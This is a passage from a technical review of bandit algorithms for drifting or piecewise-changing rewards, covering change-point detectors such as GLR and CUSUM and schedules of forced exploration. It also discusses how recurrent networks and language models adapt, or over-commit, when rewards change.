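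The variation budget has the same problem. It is zero if the coin's mean stays at 0.5, but about T/2 if the mean jumps between 0 and 1. In the second case, the theoretical bound on regret grows in proportion to T, even though the agent has almost nothing to learn.

Liu and colleagues propose a definition that doesn't refer to hidden means. A bandit is stationary if the probabilities of any sequence of rewards depend only on which arms the agent plays, not on when it plays them. By this definition, the coin that changes every round is stationary. The four-armed task is non-stationary, because two rewards from the same arm are more alike in neighbouring rounds than a hundred rounds apart.

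This settles how to classify the coin, and it makes sense to judge a problem by what an agent can observe. But the definition only gives a yes or no, so it treats a coin that changes in 99% of rounds and one that changes in 1% as equally non-stationary, although an agent should ignore the first and check the second. To choose how much to explore, it is more useful to know how long an observation continues to predict rewards.

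### When early exploitation becomes over-commitment

We can use a Kalman filter to estimate when a player in the four-armed task should return to a neglected arm. The calculation below uses the starting means from Zhang and colleagues, and assumes that the player knows how the arms drift and has tried each one once. The leading arm starts at 80 and follows its expected path, so the player's estimate for it is about 63 at round 50.

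The expected loss from checking another arm is the difference between the two arms' expected means. The expected gain is the chance of finding a better arm, multiplied by the likely lead and by how long such a lead lasts. Because leads shrink by 1.64% per round, a lead of 1 point adds up to about 60 points over a long game.

| Arm's starting mean | Rounds until a check is worth its cost | Cost at round 50 | Value at round 50 |
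|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 17 | 9 | 127 |
| 40 | 42 | 17 | 38 |
| 20 | 62 | 26 | 8 |

The values compare one check with never checking again, so they are a rough guide, not an optimal schedule. Still, they show that a player could reasonably exploit in more than 90% of the first 50 rounds. The few rounds of exploration matter a great deal, because by round 50 a player who has not returned to the second arm is passing up a check worth about 14 times the reward it would give up.

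The UCB agent in Zhang and colleagues' comparison may have made this mistake. By the earlier calculation, at round 50 it would still not have returned to an arm that gave 60 points on its only trial. Given how the arms drift, going that long without rechecking the arm is over-commitment, although a high exploitation rate at round 50 is not. If the actual sequences started with the arms closer together, the checks should have come sooner.

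The same neglect would be right if the means moved much more slowly or much faster. With random drift of 0.28 points per round and no pull towards 50, an arm that starts 20 points behind would not be worth checking at any time in a 300-round game, because it would be very unlikely to catch up. If instead the leader yields a steady 65 and half of the neglected arm's deviation from 50 disappears every round, a check would give up 15 points and gain less than 0.1, because even a very good arm would be back near 50 almost at once.

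## Can an agent detect change without being told how often it happens?

An agent that uses a sliding window or discounting forgets old rewards at the same rate whether or not anything has changed, and it needs a rough idea of the number of breakpoints to set that rate well. Instead, it can keep its whole history until it detects a change, then discard that history and start again. This doesn't require knowing the number of breakpoints, but the changes have to be large enough to stand out from the noise, and the agent has to keep trying arms it has given up on.

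### How a test finds a change

The generalised likelihood ratio test, or GLR test, checks every point in an arm's history at which its mean could have changed. Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*, combined it with a refined version of UCB in an algorithm called GLR-klUCB. For an arm with n rewards of 0 or 1, the test works like this:

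1. Split the history after reward k, and compute the average before the split, the average after it and the overall average.
2. Compute k × kl(average before, overall average) + (n − k) × kl(average after, overall average).
3. Do this for every k from 1 to n − 1, and declare a change if any result reaches a threshold.

Here kl(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)), which measures how poorly a success rate of y fits rewards that averaged x. The score is high when two averages fit the history much better than one.

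*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a detection threshold of ln(n^(3/2)/δ), where n is the length of the history and a smaller δ makes false alarms rarer. The threshold rises with n because a longer history can be split in more places, so random variation is more likely to look like a change at one of them.

The earlier arm averaged 0.7 over 500 plays before its mean dropped to 0.3. After 46 more plays, its overall average is still 0.67. Splitting its rewards at the drop gives a score of 500 × 0.0026 + 46 × 0.279, or about 14.1. With δ = 0.01, the threshold is just under 14.1, so the test raises an alarm. The next table compares this with the earlier methods, again ignoring noise. The first two columns of results show how many plays it takes for the arm's average to fall to a rival's 0.5, and the last shows how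 many it takes for the test to raise an alarm.

| New mean | Full history | Window of 100 rounds | GLR test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2,000 | 80 | 139 |
| 0.3 | 500 | 50 | 46 |
| 0 | 200 | 29 | 12 |

The test responds to a large drop faster than the window does, but more slowly to a small one. Its main advantage is that the agent doesn't have to keep relearning the arms while nothing changes, but after an alarm it has to start learning again. Besson and colleagues tried resetting every arm and resetting only the arm that changed, and found both versions competitive with other leading algorithms.

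### How many rewards a detector needs

If an arm has a long record from before the change, the number of new rewards the test needs is roughly

2 × noise variance × threshold / (size of change)²

For a history of 10,000 rewards, this gives:

| Size of change | Standard deviation of noise | δ | New rewards needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 58 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 230 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 921 |
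| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 58 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 288 |

Halving the size of the change quadruples the number of rewards needed to detect it, and halving the noise cuts that number to a quarter. Stronger protection against false alarms requires relatively few extra rewards, since making δ a hundred times smaller adds only 25%. Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Sequential Change Detection for Learning in Piecewise Stationary Bandit Environments*, prove that the GLR test can keep both the chance of a false alarm and the chance of a late detection below chosen limits.

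An agent can be unable to detect a change if it collected too few rewards beforehand. With only 50 old rewards and noise of 0.5, a change of 0.2 can't raise the score above about 4, however many new rewards arrive, because the agent's estimate of the old mean is too imprecise. The threshold at δ = 0.01 is at least 4.6. UCB samples the arms that look worst least often, so small improvements in those arms are the hardest to detect.

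### Why detection needs forced exploration

Because the agent plays the leading arm almost every round, the detector gets frequent data on whether that arm has declined. It gets hardly any data on neglected arms, so most detection methods add forced exploration, which means trying every arm on a schedule.

If the detector needs 40 new rewards from an arm and the agent is forced to try it once every 100 rounds, detection takes about 4,000 rounds. More frequent trials shorten the delay but cost more while the arm is still bad. Suppose there are two arms and 10,000 rounds, and the neglected arm is 0.5 worse than the leader until it becomes 0.5 better:

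| Forced trial once every | Detection delay | Loss from forced trials | Loss during delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rounds | 4,000 rounds | 50 | 2,000 | 2,050 |
| 50 rounds | 2,000 rounds | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 16 rounds | 640 rounds | 312 | 320 | 632 |
| 5 rounds | 200 rounds | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 |

The best spacing between forced trials is about √(T / (40 × number of changes)), where T is the number of rounds. With four changes instead of one, the agent should force trials twice as often. The agent can therefore run the test without knowing how often change happens, but it needs that information to set the best exploration schedule.

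### What the main methods must know

| Method | Sign of change | Needed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM-UCB | Rewards keep deviating from an early average | Length of game, number of breakpoints, smallest change |
| Monitored UCB | The two halves of a recent window differ | Length of game, number of breakpoints, smallest change |
| GLR-klUCB | Two averages fit the history much better than one | Length of game |
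| AdSwitch | A rejected arm does better or worse than its record implies | Length of game |
| MASTER | Rewards contradict the learner's own forecasts | A suitable performance guarantee for the learner |

Liu, Lee and Shroff designed CUSUM-UCB in *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (2018). Its detector averages an arm's first few rewards and then keeps two running totals, one for rewards above that average and one for rewards below it. Each new reward adds its deviation from the average minus a small allowance, and a total that would fall below zero resets to zero. The detector signals a change when either total reaches an alarm level. With an initial average of 0.7, an allowance of 0.1 and an alarm level of 10, a drop in the arm's mean reward to 0.3 adds 0.3 per play on average to the second total and triggers the alarm after about 34 plays.

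Liu and colleagues tested CUSUM-UCB on click data from Yahoo's front page, with five news articles as arms. Its regret grew roughly as T^0.69, while the regret of windowed and discounted UCB grew in proportion to T. However, they used the number of breakpoints to tune all three algorithms and prior knowledge of the data to set up CUSUM-UCB's change detector.

Monitored UCB compares the averages of the older and newer halves of an arm's last w rewards. This is quick to compute, but the choice of w depends on the smallest change the agent should detect. For three arms, 100,000 rounds and a change of 0.3, the formula that guarantees detection gives a w of about 3,200. A smaller w may work in practice, but without the guarantee.

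AdSwitch stops playing an arm once the evidence shows that it is worse, but still checks it occasionally. For each check, it randomly picks a size of change to look for, choosing smaller sizes less often, and plays the arm enough times in a row to detect a change of that size. Detecting a change of 0.1 takes 25 times as many plays as detecting a change of 0.5. AdSwitch doesn't know the total number of changes, so it uses the number it has detected so far to set how often it checks.

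According to Li, Hsieh and Huang (2024), in *Diminishing Exploration*, AdSwitch's computing time grows with the fourth power of the game's length (T⁴), so a game twice as long takes 16 times as much computation. Besson and colleagues could run the algorithm only after modifying it, and only in short games.

GLR-klUCB is more practical but has a weaker guarantee. When the number of breakpoints is unknown, Besson and colleagues prove near-optimal regret only for "easy" games, which have few breakpoints and large changes.

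### MASTER and its critics

Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, introduced MASTER, a wrapper that could adapt many algorithms designed for fixed reward distributions to changing ones. It divides the game into blocks that double in length and runs several copies of the algorithm in each block, with different lengths and random starting times. In each round, the shortest copy scheduled for that round chooses the arm. MASTER restarts if a copy earns more than earlier optimistic forecasts allowed, or if rewards fall too far short of the forecasts.

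In theory, this achieves the best possible order of regret without knowing the number of changes or their total size. But Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) show in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* that the thresholds are too high for the tests to work in games of practical length.

The test for disappointing rewards raises an alarm when the average shortfall reaches at least

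18 × (log₂ T + 1) × ln(T/δ) / √(rounds in the block so far)

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the shortfall can't exceed 1. In a game of 100,000 rounds, the shortfall test's threshold never drops below about 11.5, so this test can't raise an alarm. The other test's threshold is three times as high. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that both tests can work only in games of at least 1.24 billion rounds, or 143 billion for a two-armed bandit with Wei and Luo's own settings. By the same formulas, the shortfall test alone could raise an alarm in games of at least about 80 million rounds, which is still far too long for most uses.

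The regret guarantee has a similar problem, because it exceeds the largest possible loss in any game of up to 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds. For 100,000 rounds, the guaranteed limit is about 267 million points, but an agent can lose at most 100,000.

Simulations with five arms and 100,000 rounds were consistent with this. MASTER declared no changes in any of the 24 settings, each repeated 4,000 times, and did about as well as an algorithm that restarted at random in 5% of rounds. In a setting with ten changes of 0.1 to 0.4, GLR-klUCB declared 8.3 changes on average. It declared only 1.2 in a harder setting, where the arms' means started within 0.005 of one another and each of the ten changes made the worst arm the best by a small margin.

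In the same simulations, a version of UCB with a GLR detector but no forced exploration often beat GLR-klUCB, which has it. This is probably because the arms were so similar in the harder setting that UCB kept trying all of them. The simulations would have been a more demanding test of whether forced exploration is needed if an arm that looked clearly bad had become the best while the leader's rewards stayed the same.

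In the more recent *DARLING*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) argue that a central lemma in the proof of MASTER's guarantee contains an error. At the start of a block, MASTER makes a random draw for each possible starting time to decide whether a copy will start then. The lemma needs the probability that a copy starts in a particular round, given that the block has not yet restarted. Wei and Luo use the original probability, but Gerogiannis and colleagues object that earlier draws affect whether the block restarts, so the draws are no longer independent under that condition. They see no easy fix and consider the published guarantee invalid.

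This objection seems less secure than the one about thresholds. A draw for a copy that starts at round t can't affect anything before round t, so learning that the block has survived until then shouldn't change that draw's probability. But the lemma also depends on the forecast made at round t, which the draw can affect, so there may still be a gap in the proof. Even if the proof fails, the guarantee could still be true. The argument about thresholds doesn't depend on the lemma, and anyone can check it by putting numbers into the formula.

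### Exploration that slows down until the next alarm

Li, Hsieh and Huang's diminishing exploration removes the need to know the number of changes when scheduling forced trials. The agent tries every arm once in each exploration session, and the sessions become less frequent until the next alarm, when the schedule starts again. If a session starts u rounds after the last alarm, the next one starts at

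(√u + K/(2α))²

where K is the number of arms and α sets the amount of exploration. With three arms and α = 3, the gap between sessions is about √u. The agent tries every arm about once every 10 rounds when 100 rounds have passed since the alarm, and about once every 100 rounds when 10,000 have passed.

This produces about 600 forced trials in 10,000 rounds without an alarm. If the 10,000 rounds are instead split into four equal stretches that each end in an alarm, there are about 1,200 forced trials. Exploration therefore doubles when there are four times as many stretches, much as in the best schedule for a known number of changes. If a neglected arm improves 10,000 rounds after the last alarm and the detector needs 40 new rewards, detecting the improvement takes about 4,400 rounds.

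In April 2026, Li, Hsieh and colleagues extended the scheme to restless arms, whose rewards depend on a changing internal state, in *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits*. Detection is harder here because a low reward may reflect an arm's current state rather than a lasting change in its mean. They prove that exploration and detection add regret of at most order √(LMKT log T) compared with an agent that restarts at exactly the right times. M is the number of stretches between breakpoints, and L measures how long an arm's current state continues to affect its rewards.

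The agent doesn't need to know M, but the version in the proof uses monitored UCB's detector, which requires the size of the smallest change and L. The simulation had three arms and 100,000 rounds, divided into five equal stretches. The extra regret was small compared with the regret of the underlying algorithms, and regret grew much faster without detection.

This was a fairly easy test of forced exploration. The arms' means were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the best arm fell from 0.8 to 0.2 at every breakpoint, so an agent playing that arm would see the drop without any forced trials. The theory also guarantees little for this game. Even for simpler arms without internal states, the proof's upper bound on the detection delay would be at least 159,000 rounds, longer than the whole game.

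### Detection Augmented Learning

*DAL* (2025), by Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, presented Detection Augmented Learning (DAL), and a revised version followed in October 2026. DAL combines any suitable algorithm designed for unchanging rewards with a change detector and a schedule of forced trials. When the detector signals a change, DAL resets the algorithm and the detector's records. Forced trials become more frequent after each reset, so the agent explores more as it detects more changes.

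DAL also works when rewards depend on features of the options, and in that case it doesn't need to monitor every option. If 100 options are described by ten features and expected rewards are a weighted sum of those features, monitoring ten well-chosen options is enough to reveal any change in the weights.

The main theorem in the October version guarantees that DAL keeps the stationary algorithm's order of regret across breakpoints, as long as that algorithm is good enough and forced exploration doesn't dominate the loss. DAL doesn't need to be given the size or spacing of the changes, but the guarantee holds only if every change visibly shifts the mean of at least one monitored option and breakpoints are far enough apart for the detector to collect the rewards it needs.

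Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DAL on nine real datasets, including news clicks and share prices, and on 11 simulated benchmarks of 50,000 rounds, with about 9, 76 or 660 changes on average. DAL performed best or close to best throughout, even against methods that knew how much the rewards would change. Its lead was largest when changes were rare.

Forced exploration probably contributed little to these results. With ten monitored options and 50,000 rounds, the theorem's schedule forces one trial of each option about every 166,000 rounds until the first alarm, assuming natural logarithms. After trying each option once at the start, the agent would have no more forced trials unless an alarm reset the schedule. In most of the experiments, however, the detector also used rewards from the algorithm's own choices. The results are good evidence for combining a detector with a restart, but they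 don't show that this schedule would find an improvement in an option the algorithm ignores.

A separate experiment tested forced trials on their own, using detectors that saw no other rewards. It compared a fixed rotation with an adaptive rule that favours options already showing signs of change:

| Length of game | Delay, fixed rotation | Delay, adaptive rule | Changes detected, fixed | Changes detected, adaptive | Actual changes |
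|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 rounds | 1,624 | 1,030 | 5.1 | 6.3 | 9.3 |
| 1,000,000 rounds | 7,482 | 3,288 | 13.1 | 13.9 | 15.7 |

The adaptive rule reduced regret by about 13% in the longest games but made almost no difference in the shortest. The average delays exclude changes that the detector missed, and in the shorter games the fixed rotation missed nearly half of the changes.

### When drift is too gradual to trigger an alarm

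Under gradual drift, there is no clean split between old and new rewards. If an arm's mean moves steadily by v per round from the start, the averages of the two halves of its history differ by only vt/2 after t plays, and the GLR score is about

v²t³ / (32 × noise variance)

In the earlier example, an arm falls by 0.001 per round and drops below its rival after 200 rounds. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the test would raise an alarm only after about 480 plays. A greedy agent that averages its full history would switch sooner, at round 400, and one with a well-chosen window would switch at about round 240.

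The detector is more useful when drift is ten times slower. The rival arm becomes better at round 2,000 and the detector raises an alarm at about round 2,350, so the agent loses only about 6 points in between. Without a detector, the full-history agent would keep playing the declining arm until round 4,000 and lose about 200 points.

DAL's results under random drift fit this pattern. Gerogiannis and colleagues compared it with WeightUCB, a discounting method that they gave the true amount of change in each run. At the slowest drift, WeightUCB's regret was 7.3 times DAL's in one type of problem and 3.4 times in another. They suggest that very slow drift looks almost stationary over the recent past, so an algorithm built for fixed rewards does well until enough change accumulates for a restart. As drift became faster, WeightUCB's regret fell below DAL's in two of the three types of problem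 and came within 3–4% of it in the third.

Fast drift can cause too many alarms. In the four-armed drifting task, the drift is large relative to the noise, so a GLR detector would probably trigger a restart every few dozen plays of an arm. Each restart would discard both outdated rewards and recent ones that are still useful. A fixed learning rate near 0.5 suits that task better because it discounts old rewards gradually.

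## Do trained agents and language models learn to adapt?

Windows, discounts and change detectors follow rules written in advance. An agent can instead learn to respond to change by practising on many games, but what it learns depends on whether rewards changed in those games. Recurrent neural networks trained on drifting arms do about as well as people. In the main study of language models trained on bandits, every practice game had fixed rewards.

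### How an agent adapts without retraining

In *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners*, Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent neural networks on bandits with drifting rewards. In each round, a network receives its last choice and the resulting reward, picks the next arm, and passes its internal state on to the next round. Training adjusted each network's weights over many games to increase the reward it earned. Tuzsus and colleagues then froze the weights for testing, but the network could still adapt within a game because its internal state depended on the rewards it had received.

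A language model's weights also stay the same while it plays, but its prompt contains the history of the game. How well it can adapt depends heavily on how the prompt presents that history. Suppose an arm gives ten rewards of 1 followed by ten of 0. A full list shows the drop, but a summary such as "20 pulls, average reward 0.5" would be the same if the zeros had come first, so a model given only the summary can't detect whether the arm has got worse or better.

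An agent trained on fixed rewards can learn to commit early because exploring late rarely increases its total reward. In a 50-round game, trying another arm in round 45 can improve at most five later choices, and an arm that was bad in its first 20 tries won't have improved since. An agent trained on changing rewards should instead learn to give more weight to recent rewards and to recheck neglected arms about as often as the drift makes worthwhile.

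Tuzsus and colleagues cite earlier work that supports this. Ordinary recurrent networks trained on fixed-reward bandits failed when rewards drifted, but networks with random noise in their internal calculations adapted. One plausible reason is that noise gradually corrupts old estimates, so the network can't learn to rely on them indefinitely.

The way rewards change during training probably matters too. If two arms always swap rewards, a drop in one means a rise in the other, and an agent can do well by staying with one arm until its rewards fall. That habit would fail if a neglected arm improved while the current one stayed the same.

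### Recurrent networks on drifting arms

Tuzsus and colleagues compared 24 network designs on the four-armed drifting task. The best design added noise to the calculations of a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which has gates that control what it remembers. This design performed about as well as Chakroun and colleagues' 31 participants but showed no sign of directed exploration.

*Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity* (Flimm, Tuzsus and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger networks explore differently. It used the same design in six sizes, from 48 to 576 hidden units, which hold the internal state, with 30 networks of each size. Every network practised on 50,000 games of 300 rounds before playing the same three reward sequences as the human participants.

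| Measure | 48 units | 576 units | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 1,394 | 1,209 | 1,390 |
| Rounds in which the player switched arms | 15% | 13% | 29% |
| Uncertainty bonus φ | Not clearly above 0 | 0.80 | 1.48 |
| β (higher means less random choice) | 0.118 | 0.163 | 0.168 |

The largest networks switched arms less than half as often as people but earned no less, so staying with an arm for a long time was not in itself a mistake in this task. These networks also had a stronger tendency than people to repeat choices regardless of reward.

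Network size had a clear effect on strategy but not on performance. Only the 576-unit networks had a φ clearly above zero, which suggests that they sought out uncertain arms. Their lower regret could be due to chance. It also leaves out two failed training runs, since Flimm and colleagues retrained two of these networks after their regret came out above 8,000. Including those runs would have raised the group's average regret to at least about 1,660, worse than that of the smallest networks and of people. A large network may therefore learn a good strategy in most training runs but fail badly in a few.

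The φ values call for the same caution as Zhang and colleagues' results, because Flimm and colleagues also used a Kalman filter to stand in for each player's own estimates. People's φ was 0.88 in Zhang and colleagues' study and 1.48 in Flimm and colleagues' study, so the value depends on how the model treats repetition.

Tuzsus and colleagues examined the internal activity of the 48-unit networks for another explanation of their switching. When a network explored, its expected reward was low and the internal signals that normally predicted its next choice were disrupted. They compare this pattern to "win-stay, lose-shift". An agent that behaved this way would leave a declining arm fairly quickly but could miss an improvement in another arm while its current one still gave high rewards.

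The amount of drift in training also affects how well a network adapts. In an earlier experiment cited by Flimm and colleagues, networks trained with medium or varied drift adapted better to new drift rates than networks trained only with slow drift. Flimm and colleagues' own networks were probably tested on almost the same drift they had trained on. The stated variances are 10 in training and 2.8 in the test, but 2.8 is almost certainly the standard deviation in the human sequences. If 10 really is a variance, typical steps were 3.2 points in training and 2.8 in the test. The results therefore show that training can produce good adaptation to a familiar kind of drift, but they give little evidence about unfamiliar kinds.

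### How bandit training made language models greedier

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained two small language models, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, to play bandits in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from 32,000 worked examples of calculating each arm's UCB score and choosing the arm with the highest. In reinforcement learning, it played 50-round games and received one of three training signals: the reward from the arm, a score based on the arm's true mean, or a point for each choice that matched UCB's.

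The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model in 64 test games, each with five arms and 300 rounds. The last column counts games in which the player never chose the best arm from round 150 onwards.

| Player | Average reward | Chose best arm | Exploitation rate | Abandoned best arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before bandit training | 0.79 | 63% | 65% | 0 of 64 |
| Supervised on UCB examples | 1.05 | 81% | 96% | 4 of 64 |
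| Reinforcement, arm's reward | 1.01 | 80% | 92% | 3 of 64 |
| Reinforcement, arm's true mean | 1.01 | 81% | 96% | 4 of 64 |
| Reinforcement, matching UCB | 1.05 | 86% | 97% | 6 of 64 |
| UCB | 1.04 | 81% | 95% | 3 of 64 |
| Greedy agent | 1.01 | 72% | 98% | 16 of 64 |

Every trained version earned more on average than the original model, which explored too much. But the trained versions sometimes gave up on the best arm for good, which the original never did. Of the trained versions, the model trained to match UCB chose the best arm most often, but it also gave up on that arm in the most games. It did so in six games and UCB did so in three, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference between six and the original model's zero is harder to attribute to chance.

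Chen and colleagues attribute the greediness to what the training signal rewarded. UCB exploits in 83% of the first 50 rounds, so a model can match most of UCB's choices by picking the arm with the highest average reward. The few exploratory choices are harder to learn and contribute little to the total score.

The model's written reasoning shows what it learned instead. In 98% of cases it used a formula like this one:

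score = average reward + C × √(ln(n + 1) / n)

This formula has ln(n + 1) inside the square root, where n is the number of times the agent has tried the arm, while standard UCB has the logarithm of the round number. The learned bonus doesn't grow while the agent ignores an arm, so two unlucky rewards can rule the arm out permanently. With C = 0.5, as in Chen and colleagues' UCB, an arm tried twice keeps a bonus of 0.37 until the agent tries it again. Under standard UCB, its bonus would be 0.70 at round 50 and 0.84 at round 300. The model also made arithmetic mistakes, and when it departed from the formula, it usually chose the arm with the highest average.

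None of the tests had changing rewards. The learned formula suggests that the model would adapt poorly if a neglected arm improved, because nothing would raise that arm's score. The prompt would also make it harder to adapt, since it gave only the number of pulls and the average reward for each arm. Even a model with a perfect strategy for changing rewards couldn't use it with that information.

In longer games, the supervised model's calculation errors jumped at round 51, just beyond the length of its training games. A model that learns to follow a procedure may therefore fail in later rounds for reasons unrelated to over-commitment.

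### Labels and instructions can replace exploration

UCB ignores the names of arms, but a language model may treat them as evidence. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models a choice of three arms with fixed mean rewards of 75, 50 and 25. Some arms had random strings as names, while others had labels such as "Highest" and "Lowest" or descriptions that suggested how good they were. The misleading version swapped the labels of the best and worst arms.

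These are the results when the task was to recommend clothing and rewards had no noise. A regret of 0 means always choosing the best arm, and 1 means always choosing the worst.

| Model | Type of label | Helpful labels | Misleading labels | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Rank | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Rank | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Rank | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
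| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Description | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.15 |

UCB's regret was 0.15, which is the regret from trying each arm once in a ten-round game. OLMo's regret was 0.00 with helpful rank labels because it chose the arm called "Highest" from the start. When that label was on the worst arm, OLMo still chose it and never tried the better arms, so its regret was 1.00. Each condition had only ten runs, but that is enough to detect a difference this large.

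This is over-commitment with a cause other than belief inertia. A sliding window can discard old rewards, but the label stays in the prompt. If rewards change and labels don't, a label that was once helpful becomes misleading. Austin and colleagues didn't test this, since their rewards were fixed.

Models also explored much more when rewards were negative, even though the differences between arms were the same. In a separate test, Austin and colleagues set the first reward to values between −2 and 2, and Qwen and OLMo became much more likely to try another arm when that reward was below zero. A drop from 75 to 25 might therefore prompt less exploration than a drop from 25 to −25, so experiments on changing rewards should try both.

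Instructions can counteract some of this. A warning that labels might mislead slightly increased the number of arms the models tried, and adding "Make sure to explore" increased it much more. The extra exploration usually reduced regret when labels were misleading and raised it when they were helpful.

Small differences in a prompt's wording can affect how well a model explores. In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) told older models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, to maximise reward either by "pulling the arm" with the highest chance of success or by "finding out which arm" had it. With the first wording, the models often committed early to a worse arm. The second improved exploration, but it still suggests that there is one best arm to find, so a model could follow it perfectly without checking the other arms again later.

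### What happens when the rules change?

Few studies have tested 2026 models on bandits with drifting or reversing rewards, so most of the direct evidence comes from older models. Besides Zhang and colleagues' results, it includes a test of Centaur, a language model trained on records of human choices. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) gave Centaur a two-armed bandit in which the better arm became the worse one at round 50. Centaur responded weakly to the change, and its behavior varied widely between runs. In some, it kept choosing the initially better arm to the end. Centaur was trained to predict what people do, so this doesn't show how a model trained to earn rewards would behave.

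Older general-purpose models also had trouble dropping a rule. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), GPT, Claude and Gemini models sorted cards by a rule that changed without warning. Their most common error was sticking to a previous rule.

Two newer studies test more recent models on hidden changes, although neither uses a standard bandit. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave language-model agents three groups of tools that could all do the same job, but only one group worked at a time. Group A worked for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. After turn 40, Ye continued each run in three ways: B kept working, A worked again, or C worked for the first time. This table shows the share of tasks that the agents completed after turn 40:

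| Model | B still works | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

All four models had the most trouble with C, which had never worked before. C is like a neglected arm that improves, except that the old choice also stops working, which gives the agent a reason to try other options. Ye included runs with no change, so long conversations alone can't explain the drop.

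GPT-5.5's good result depended on being able to call several tools in one turn. When C was the working group, the model called all three groups in about half of its turns. GPT-5.5 might have done much worse in a bandit, which allows only one choice per round.

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on decisions governed by a hidden rule. For example, a model might have to choose how strongly to respond to a security alert without knowing which features of the alert mattered. It could test cases of its own before deciding. Partway through, the rule changed without notice. One feature stopped mattering, another began to matter, and a third reversed its effect.

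On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice scores 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67 and GPT-6 Sol scored 62. Six models did clearly better than chance before the rewards changed. Their scores then fell by an average of 27 points, and at the end they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level. When the rewards didn't change, the average score over the whole task was 6 points higher, although GPT-6 Sol's score was almost the same.

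When Wang and colleagues required the models to keep testing cases, the average number of different tests rose from 34 to 54, but scores fell by 2 points. Forced exploration works in a bandit because any trial of an improved arm gives useful evidence. But when a rule depends on several features, an agent also has to choose tests that reveal which part has changed.

### Noticing a change and acting on it

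Suppose an arm's mean reward falls from 0.7 to 0.3, and two agents are still playing it 20 rounds later. When asked for the arm's current mean, one answers 0.65 and the other 0.35. The first agent hasn't detected the change, while the second has detected it but hasn't acted on it. Their choices are identical, so a score based only on choices would be the same for both.

The reversal task in *Reflection-Bench* (2024) treats a model's last five choices as its belief about the reward probabilities. If the better arm pays off 80% of the time, a model that always chooses it appears to believe that the figure is 100%, so it loses points even though it is making the best choice.

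Fitted learning rates have a similar weakness because they are inferred from choices, so a fast learner with a strong habit of repeating itself can look like a slow learner. This caveat applies to *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), which found that language models in fixed-reward bandits learned slowly, chose almost deterministically and rechecked too little. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, mostly left the strategy unchanged.

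Three extra measurements would help to separate the two failures:

| Measurement | Agent hasn't noticed | Agent has noticed but doesn't act |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for each arm's current mean | Gives outdated estimates | Gives updated estimates |
| Let a simple program play the arm with the highest stated estimate | Program stays with the old arm | Program switches |
| Tell the agent that rewards have changed | Agent starts to adapt | Agent keeps its old choice |

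Researchers should ask the questions in a copy of the conversation, because asking about a change can make a model look for one. Asking the same questions in games without a change would show how often the model reports changes that didn't happen.

An agent may also miss a change because it can't see the rewards of arms it isn't playing. Showing it every arm's rewards would test this. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), participants could see what reward the option they hadn't chosen would have given, and language models strongly favoured whichever option had just done best, which is the opposite of slow learning. The tasks and models differ from those in the rigidity study, but the contrast suggests that some apparent rigidity comes from missing information.

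Wang and colleagues come closest to directly measuring whether models notice a change. They asked each model, before the change and again at the end, which features mattered, and kept the answers out of the later conversation. The model gave the same description both times in 36% of the episodes they could assess. For GPT-6 Luna, the figure was 66%. The four models that were best at identifying the changes also had the four highest decision scores, in the same order.

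This suggests that failing to detect the change is a large part of the problem, but a model that never learned the old rule can't describe how it changed either. Comparing answers with decisions within each episode, for models that had the old rule right, would make this clearer.

Ye's results suggest that agents sometimes fail to act on evidence they already have. In one version of the tool test, the prompt included instructions to reuse the tool that had last worked and to switch groups after a failure. With this prompt, GPT-5.5's score for concentrating on the working group after every change rose from 0.14 to 0.86, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose from 0.38 to 0.74. Since tools reported their failures openly, both models already had the evidence they needed and mostly lacked a rule for using it. The same prompt barely helped MiMo-V2.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which may not have registered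 the failures or may not have followed the instructions.

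## How do people adjust when rewards drift?

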